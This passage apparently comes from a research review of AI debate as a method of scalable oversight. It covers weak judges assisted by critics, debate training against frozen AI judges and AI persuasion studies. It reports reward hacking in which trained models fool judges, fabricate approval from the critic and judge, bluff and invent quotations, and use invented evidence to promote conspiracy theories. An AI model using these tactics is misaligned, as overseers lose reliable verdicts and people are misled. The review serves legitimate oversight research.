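| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.74 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% → 53% |

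In one coding problem, the program had to build a tree, a branching structure of n points. Each point has a count, which is the number of points on the branch that starts there, including the point itself, and the counts had to add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, went through the examples supplied with the problem, marked each as passed and approved the program.

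In the debate, the critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself and then tried three points with a total of 3. The first point's branch contains all three points and the other two branches contain at least one each, so the total can't be less than 5. The program would have accepted 3, and the judge correctly rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge failed to do this on a simpler problem. The proposer's program gave the right answer for every whole number except 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic correctly said that the program failed at 0, but wrongly said that it would print 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the program didn't have. The judge dismissed the objection and approved the program with 99% confidence.

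Checking also protects judges against bad critics. On the coding problems, critics objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of debates, often after tracing the program incorrectly. In one case, the critic skipped a line that lowered a counter, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the skipped line. A judge who doesn't trace the program has no good way to tell this objection from a sound one.

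### What five pairings can't settle

Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters. The gpt-oss judge had little to gain from its critic, however it used the criticism, because it was right 83.3% of the time from the solution alone and the critic was right 79.8%. To separate the conditions, Elasky and colleagues would need to pair a judge that doesn't check with a critic that is clearly better than it.

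In the three successful pairings, the judge could also have done about as well by copying the critic. The critics were right 78%, 91% and 89% of the time, in the order of the table, and the judges who heard them were right 81%, 92% and 88% of the time. Copying was safe because the critics had no reason to mislead. For the coding problems, their instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review. This experiment did not include critics who sometimes lie, which should show the value of checking most clearly because a judge who copied a dishonest critic would pass on its errors.

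Also, no pair of models attempted both the puzzles and the code. Both pairs that attempted the puzzles improved, but only one of the three that attempted code did. The experiment would probably have missed gains of less than about three points for gpt-oss and five for the small Qwen judge. Claude Opus labelled which judges had checked, and nobody compared its labels with a human reading, but a drop from 82% to 31% is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

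Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the pattern as a capability threshold for the judge in their plain-language account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Elasky and colleagues have since reported that the same three pairings also improve on mathematics. If there is a threshold, it is not the ability to solve the problem, because Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight on its own but correctly judged more than nine in ten solutions after a debate.

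### Why the rebuttals made no difference

Elasky and colleagues also showed judges only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the verdicts matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not differ measurably. The critic's opening usually contained the claim that mattered, such as the minimum total for the tree. Once the judge had tested that claim, further argument seldom changed the verdict.

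Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, changed 132 of its 988 verdicts when it read the rebuttals, but its error rate stayed almost the same. Of those changes, 104 were from rejecting the solution to accepting it.

The experiment tested only the effect of reading rebuttals, because the solutions and the critics' opening positions were the same with and without the later speeches. It couldn't show whether debaters would argue more carelessly if they expected no reply. It also didn't train the debaters, who might learn to make better use of later rounds. For labelling an answer once, though, a single criticism seems to work as well as a debate and takes less computation.

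### Advisers who try to agree

If honest critics help a weak judge, the two sides may not need to be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, proposes that two AI advisers work out their disagreement together. After each exchange, either adviser may keep its answer or adopt the other's, whereas in the paper's debates each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds. The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and one of them was right.

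The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged 19.6% on their own. They reached 49.2% with debate and 62.1% with the collaborative method. They reached 57.0% when they read separate arguments from advisers who had not seen each other's work, so debate did worse than keeping the advisers apart.

Whether cooperation beat debate depended on the judge. The researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by their unaided accuracy on each set of questions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the advisers. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can learn from a dispute that only confuses a weaker one. The evidence is thin because it comes from three judges and one pair of advisers, and the differences have no published margins of error.

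The weak judge also does little under this method except accept the answer the advisers agree on. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in a check with GPT-4o-mini the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how often the advisers agree on the right answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, judges advised by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were right only about 38% of the time. The two models must have agreed on a wrong answer in about 60% of cases, although one of them had started with the right answer. The same judges were right about 57% of the time when they were given separate arguments instead.

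The researchers also tested whether cooperation did better simply because the weaker adviser gave in to the stronger, which was right on about 65% of the questions. When they rebalanced the questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, cooperation still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. But they assumed that both advisers were honest. A deceptive adviser that could persuade its partner would almost certainly persuade the judge as well.

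The theorem behind the method, that weak judges can't settle complex disputes, also makes the questionable assumption that a judge that can't answer a question alone can't judge between two answers to it. Gemini 3 Flash's results on the puzzles show that a model can be poor at finding solutions and still good at assessing them with a critic's help.

### As the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well a judge would cope with much more capable debaters. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, and gave each model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. The results were similar for QuALITY stories and logic problems. On yes-or-no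 questions about encyclopedia articles, ability made little difference in either role.

Engels and colleagues then extended these trends to larger gaps. They considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. Oversight has to succeed at every link, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each link. They looked for the best number of links across a gap of 400 rating points, at which users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

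The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other forms of oversight, such as finding malicious code. Debate's lead is mostly an artefact of scoring, because a judge who picks a debater at random succeeds half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other three. At this gap, debate would be only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. Success generally falls as the gap grows, and for debate it levels off at about 50%. These figures are projected from fitted lines rather than measured in actual chains.

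The capability gap between debaters and judge can also be too small. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, which would fit both their own results with AI judges and those of Kenton and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest measuring the gap by how much better the critic is than the judge at recognising right answers to the questions at hand. They recommend testing this on a small sample with known answers before relying on debate. That is practical for code, but much harder for research proposals and other work that nobody can readily mark as right or wrong.

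## Training debaters against a judge that does not change

When the judge's verdict is the reward in training, a mistake the judge rarely makes can become common. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of wrong solutions that call a doubtful step "well known" and 10% of other wrong solutions. If a model uses that phrase in one out of 100 wrong solutions, the judge accepts 10.5% of its wrong solutions, and hardly anyone would notice the flaw. But the phrase makes a wrong solution six times as likely to win, so training makes the model use it more often. Once the model uses it every time, the same judge accepts 60% of its wrong solutions.

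This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something prevents it. They hope a debate opponent can prevent this.

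### What happens without an opponent

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems. A frozen AI judge, which the training never updates, decided whether each solution was right. The table shows how the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, did on new problems under three judges from the same family.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Solutions the judge accepted, before → after | Solutions that were right, before → after |
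|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The solutions that fooled even the best judge were fluent. One added up 5, 8 and 28 drawings correctly until the last line, where it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge may not be the reason accuracy stayed flat under it, since the model being trained did not measurably improve when Wang trained it on the true answers either. The declines under the other two judges are harder to attribute to something other than the judge.

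Wang also asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's own skill or on its lead over the model in training. Across 12 pairings, judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69). In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled about three times sooner than a more skilful judge with a smaller lead. This suggests that skill matters more, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged.

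Giving the judge more time to reason may not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against reasoning judges scored well even with a stronger judge by learning to write misleading answers. These answers also did well on a public benchmark that uses an AI judge. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful.

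### Self-play on hidden-text questions

The first successful debate training was on QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. An earlier project at Anthropic (2023) planned to train both the debaters and the judge, using questions with known answers, but it produced no significant increase in judge accuracy. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier studies, then froze it before training the debaters. They fine-tuned it mainly because, before fine-tuning, the model was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

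The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It first imitated transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then debated copies of itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from both. If one speech left the judge 70% confident in the debater's answer on average and the other 55%, training made the model more likely to write speeches like the first, whether or not that answer was correct.

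The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% before self-play. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over the same training (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, with the judge agreeing with them 50% of the time instead of 36%, but judge accuracy did not improve.

The two kinds of training also produced different habits. Debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. Consultants quoted about 70% less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the text the final consultant quoted in its second speech was already in its first. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o, its preferences had a correlation of 0.98 with the trained judge's for debaters, but only 0.51 for consultants. They infer that the consultants had learned what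 worked on one judge. The increase in quotation is better evidence than the agreement between judges that the debaters had learned something useful, since misleading arguments can also work on several judges.

Having an opponent seems to have kept the debaters honest during training, even though the earlier comparison with two separate consultants indicated that the opponent's rebuttals added little. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, which makes bluffing less effective. The test was fairly mild, however, because there were two rounds of training and the judge could rely on genuine quotations.

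### Mathematics with a frozen, weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, is a harder test because nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

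In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, the model played both the proposer, which wrote the solution, and a critic, which read it and wrote a short criticism before the judge decided. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange, and each side's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

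### Measuring whether the judge still works

The researchers couldn't detect exploitation from the reward alone, because it rises both when solutions improve and when they only become more convincing. They therefore compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, which they did not use for training. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

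Suppose a judge reads 100 solutions, of which 70 are right:

| | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 63 (true positives, TP) | 9 (false positives, FP) |
| Judge rejects | 7 (false negatives, FN) | 21 (true negatives, TN) |

The coefficient is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC = (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28) ≈ 0.61

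Now suppose the model learns to sound more convincing without getting better at maths, and the judge accepts 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The reward rises from 72% to 96%, while the coefficient falls to 0.20. The coefficient would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject right solutions, so it can detect exploitation by either side.

### Two points higher, and no collapse

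Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily, and accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. For comparison, the researchers trained the model on the true answers, with no judge.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
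| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers is 4.7 points. Debate recovered 2.1 of them:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

Debate's lead over the baseline is statistically clear by the researchers' calculation, but the 45% is imprecise. Their published margins imply a rough range of 15% to 75%. That range is too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, and the researchers ran the training on true answers only once.

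The stability matters more than the two points, because finding the peak requires the true answers, and a developer who had those would train on them directly. A developer without them wouldn't know when to stop, and training against the judge alone would eventually make the model worse.

One baseline failure involved a problem in which a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one by one during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question was how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The correct answer is 704, which allows for letter 9 having already been typed or arriving later in the afternoon. The model got 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. It also made up approval from the critic and the judge, neither of which had responded yet, and the judge accepted the solution.

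By 30% of the way through baseline training, about 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so the solutions must have caused it to check less.

With a critic, the model did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts. In one debate, it found a minimum by using a value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solution. The researchers don't know exactly why debate kept the judge reliable, but criticism like this would reduce the reward for a convincing wrong answer.

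Learning to fool the judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning maths. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new ones, but the judge's reward fell much less. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. If so, a few exploitable problems in the training data could teach a model to fool the judge on many others.

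### Incentives overrode instructions

The critic's usual prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely conceded later, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Critics prompted to find the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. The reward overrode these instructions about a fifth of the way through training, after which the model solved problems about as accurately as usual. Debate again protected the judge better than the baseline did. This is a mild test of misalignment, because a model that has only been told to deceive is easier to correct than one that has learned to.

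The judge limited how much a good critic could achieve. When the researchers trained a critic on the true answers, it learned to tell reasonably well whether solutions were right, but it progressed slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspected that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge stubbornly ignored sound criticism, which would give the critic little incentive to learn to provide it.

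### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the model exploited this judge sooner than the normal one. A critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With that extra round, the weakened judge was less reliable than the normal judge with a critic but deteriorated at a similar rate, which may explain why final accuracy was nearly the same. The extra round had shown no advantage with the normal judge.

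The critic often bluffed, claiming that the proposer had misread the problem or inventing quotations, and the proposer used capital letters and accusations in its reply. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the reply. The extra round therefore improved the verdicts even though neither side became more honest, perhaps because the proposer could expose some of the bluffs.

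### The limit on the critic's words

All these results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary experiments without a limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, including those the proposer had solved correctly, so accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured longer text, as AI judges did in earlier experiments and human judges did in the first experiments with people.

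The researchers deducted reward from the critic when it exceeded a word limit, and tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. All three prevented this collapse. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers believe that, with current models, debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

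A word limit removes one way to exploit the judge's bias but does not correct the bias. It also restricts honest critics, who may need several paragraphs to explain why a proof fails, even though a false statement about a solution may take only one sentence. In competition maths, a critic can often refute a solution by pointing to a single wrong step, so 150 words may be enough. The same limit could be much more restrictive for criticism of a research proposal or a large program. The researchers did not establish at what length above 150 words the protection fails, or whether a stronger judge could safely read longer criticism.

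The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before attacking it, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible attack. The researchers accept some of this imbalance because they want solutions that survive a determined critic, even one that lies. This is reasonable as long as right solutions survive more often than wrong ones.

### When the critic did learn to exploit the judge

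Another experiment from 2026 trained a proposer and a critic on maths problems with a weaker frozen judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticism and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because training compares solutions with each other. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 56 of 70 right solutions and 29 of 30 wrong ones. The judge is right only 43% of the time, but a right solution still has a 20% chance of winning, compared with 3% for a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. The proposer can learn only while right solutions keep some advantage, which they would lose if the critic won every time.

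The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. In the other experiment, the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the judge could already assess the solutions, so the model's reasoning was limited to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. In their own experiment, solving and criticising were both still difficult, so the model had skills to learn. This explanation is plausible, since a critic can seldom win with a genuine objection when most solutions are correct. But nobody has tested it by training on easy and hard problems with all else equal.

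The word limit is at least as good an explanation. Critics in the other experiment could write up to 768 tokens, several times the DeepMind critics' limit. When the DeepMind team removed that limit, they saw much the same failure, with the same models and the same kind of problem, so the two results may be less contradictory than they seem.

Two other features can't explain the difference by themselves, because both experiments shared them. Critics received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct, and they could make the final argument. These features may encourage spurious criticism, but the DeepMind judge remained reliable despite them. Carro and colleagues regard debate training as promising but still consider preventing judge exploitation an open problem.

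### Does the critic need to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, looked for a cheaper way to study training in 2026. Instead of changing a model's weights, the group generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each criticism. It could then imitate stronger training by picking the best of a larger random sample from these. If a solution has rank r among N, with the judge's favourite ranked N, the probability of picking it as the best of n draws is:

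P = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

Ten draws from 50 solutions include the judge's favourite about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The critic's version picks the criticism that most lowers the judge's score. Earlier researchers had also made debaters more persuasive by choosing among drafts, but Arcadia measured whether the chosen solutions were right and could strengthen the proposer and the critic separately.

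The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to answer yes or no without reasoning. On programming problems and formal proofs, picking the solutions this judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic countered this, but picking the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference. A reply from the proposer helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on proofs.

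This negative result is weak. The main test used only 28 problems, and the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter, so small benefits would have been hard to detect. The critics also could not reason privately, so they sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which could make the judge distrust them.

On some problems, choosing a better critic helped. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critic tested it on a network with two branches of one step each, calculated an average of 6, and concluded that the formula happened to be right. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. When a stronger critic said the average for the same network was 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, but the true average is 5, so the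 judge was convinced by an incorrect calculation that it had no chance to check.

In a follow-up, Arcadia found that extra criticisms helped a lot when the group averaged the judge's scores over them instead of picking the harshest criticism. This suggests that the judge's scores varied a good deal depending on which criticism it read. Averaging reduces this error, while searching for the harshest criticism may select for it.

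Arcadia's result seems to conflict with the DeepMind team's preliminary finding that critics that didn't learn during training were no better than no critic. A difference in the strength of the training may explain this. Picking the best of ten solutions puts limited pressure on the proposer, and an ordinary critic may be enough to expose the proposer's tricks. Over a long training run, the proposer could learn to get past a critic that never changes, just as it learned to get past the judge. Testing this would require running full training twice on the same problems, once with a fixed critic and once with a critic that keeps learning.

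## AI persuasion experiments without an opposing speaker

In most experiments on AI persuasion, one AI talks to one person and no one argues the other side. Researchers ask the person to rate a statement from 0 to 100, let the AI argue for a position, then ask for the rating again. They report how far ratings moved, usually compared with the change among people who chatted about something else. Many of the statements concern government policy and have no correct answer, so a shift in their ratings can't show whether anyone became more accurate.

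Even on questions with a correct answer, a large shift in belief may not bring people closer to it. If an AI moves listeners 12 points towards whichever side it defends, and defends the true side half the time, their average belief in the truth doesn't change. It rises only if the AI moves people further when defending the true side than when defending the false one, which is the single-speaker version of a truth advantage.

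Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, directly measured persuasion's effect on accuracy. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, so the design amounts to consultancy with an assigned side.

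| Persuader | Accuracy when persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, paid for success | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether arguing for correct or incorrect answers, and on average its listeners did no better than people who took the quiz alone.

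Wrong answers were easier to change than right ones, but people started with fewer of them, which partly explains why Claude's truthful and deceptive arguments shifted accuracy by similar amounts. Alone, people were wrong on 29.8% of the questions, and truthful arguments reduced that by 12.2 percentage points, or about 41%. They were right on 70.2%, and deceptive arguments reduced that by 15.1 points, or about 22%.

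### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) avoided this imbalance by recruiting undecided people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a short text conversation. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant defending a false claim.

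| AI model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

All these models except the GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction were allowed to invent evidence. Across the models, neither arguing for the theory nor arguing against it was consistently more persuasive. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points.

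The case for a conspiracy theory made many people slightly more credulous, but the case against it more often produced large changes in belief, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Even so, listeners rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it.

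The accuracy instruction cut the false side's persuasive effect by roughly two thirds and barely changed the true side's. The share of false claims in the arguments for a conspiracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Some of the drop in persuasion came from the about 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size.

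It did this with statements that were mostly true, chosen and arranged to suggest something false. Checking each claim separately can't stop this, but an opponent in a debate can supply the missing context.

### Correction and sharing

The people who had heard the case for a conspiracy then received a correction, the closest these experiments came to including an opponent. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. A new AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

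This figure is encouraging for debate, but the notice makes it hard to interpret. People knew from the notice which speaker to distrust, and the corrector had the last word. A debate judge gets no such notice and hears the liar accuse the honest side in return. Costello and colleagues did not test the rebuttal without the notice, so nobody knows how much of the 19 points the rebuttal would have achieved alone.

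In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share a post opposing it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised willingness to share a supporting post by just under nine points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini raised it by four. People seem to need more convincing to repeat a doubtful claim in public than to privately believe it more. A debate verdict is probably more like the public post than the private rating if the judge has to answer for it.

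### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes an AI persuasive. It covered 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most successful strategy, providing a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average.

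The researchers then counted the checkable claims in the conversations and used an AI with web search to rate their accuracy. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used the other strategies.

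Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar effect. In one test, a second model picked the reply it expected to shift opinion most from at least 12 drafts, much as Khan and colleagues' debaters chose among 16. With open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Khan and colleagues' judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but unlike the listeners in this test, they heard an opposing debater and had a quotation checker.

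The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers instructed a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The models apparently made more claims than they had good evidence for, and nothing in the conversation penalised the extra errors.

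In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in an average condition. A listener therefore has to cope with about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

### Champion debaters and a slowed-down AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The people included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI moved opinions further than they did. It also beat 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

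The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also limited an AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
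| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI was no better at arguing than coached champion debaters. The difference between them was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The AI's advantage came from making more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation without the restriction and 12 with it.

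Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims come to one every 23 seconds, during which the listener also has to read the rest of the message and write a reply. Nobody can check claims that quickly. Recchia and colleagues' participants had about 20 minutes to research a single answer and still became more confident in wrong answers. The listeners in these conversations evidently didn't check all the claims, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

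The number of claims may not be the whole explanation, since the restriction changed length and speed together. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that roughly halving the length of an AI's replies did not weaken its effect on people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or arguments weakened it substantially. But that cut in length was much milder than the one from 294 words to 55, and a false theory may have a few decisive facts against it, whereas a policy dispute seldom does. If so, volume matters most on questions that no single claim settles, which are also the questions a judge would find hardest.

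Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's lead over people to its greater use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI used fewer of these words than the humans did and was still more persuasive, so confident vocabulary explains at most part of AI's advantage.

### Which listeners move

Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments to look for traits that predicted how far an AI could persuade someone in either direction. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent AI users were harder. More educated people were slightly more resistant. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference. Knowledge of the issue made some difference in the experiments with champion debaters, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 among better informed ones.

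Picking debate judges by these traits would be a mistake, because none of these figures measures whether good arguments persuade a person more than bad ones do. Someone who is hard to persuade will resist the honest debater as well as the dishonest one, as GPT-5-nano did when it judged legal arguments.

Whether listeners know the speaker's purpose can matter more than any of these traits. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 people in Britain talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 with a label identifying it as AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade participants and quoted its instructions, and they reported arguing back more in their heads.

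Debate judges already know that each side has a position to defend, so persuasion studies probably overstate how easily one speaker would sway them. Knowing that a speaker is trying to persuade them doesn't always make people harder to sway, though. In *Just the Facts*, neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate made much difference. The chatbot's notice in the British experiment also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which may have caused much of the suspicion.

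Listeners can also learn from experience to distrust a persuader. Over the ten questions in Liu and colleagues' quiz, participants became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. Their willingness to follow it when it argued for right answers did not measurably fall. A judge who sees many debates might improve in the same way, provided the judge can notice the errors.

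### What an opponent can answer

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggested that AI arguments on both sides of a question might cancel out. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) offers a small hint of this. In that study, 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. However, the study had only 83 participants, and a third of those whose chatbot agreed with them also changed their opinion.

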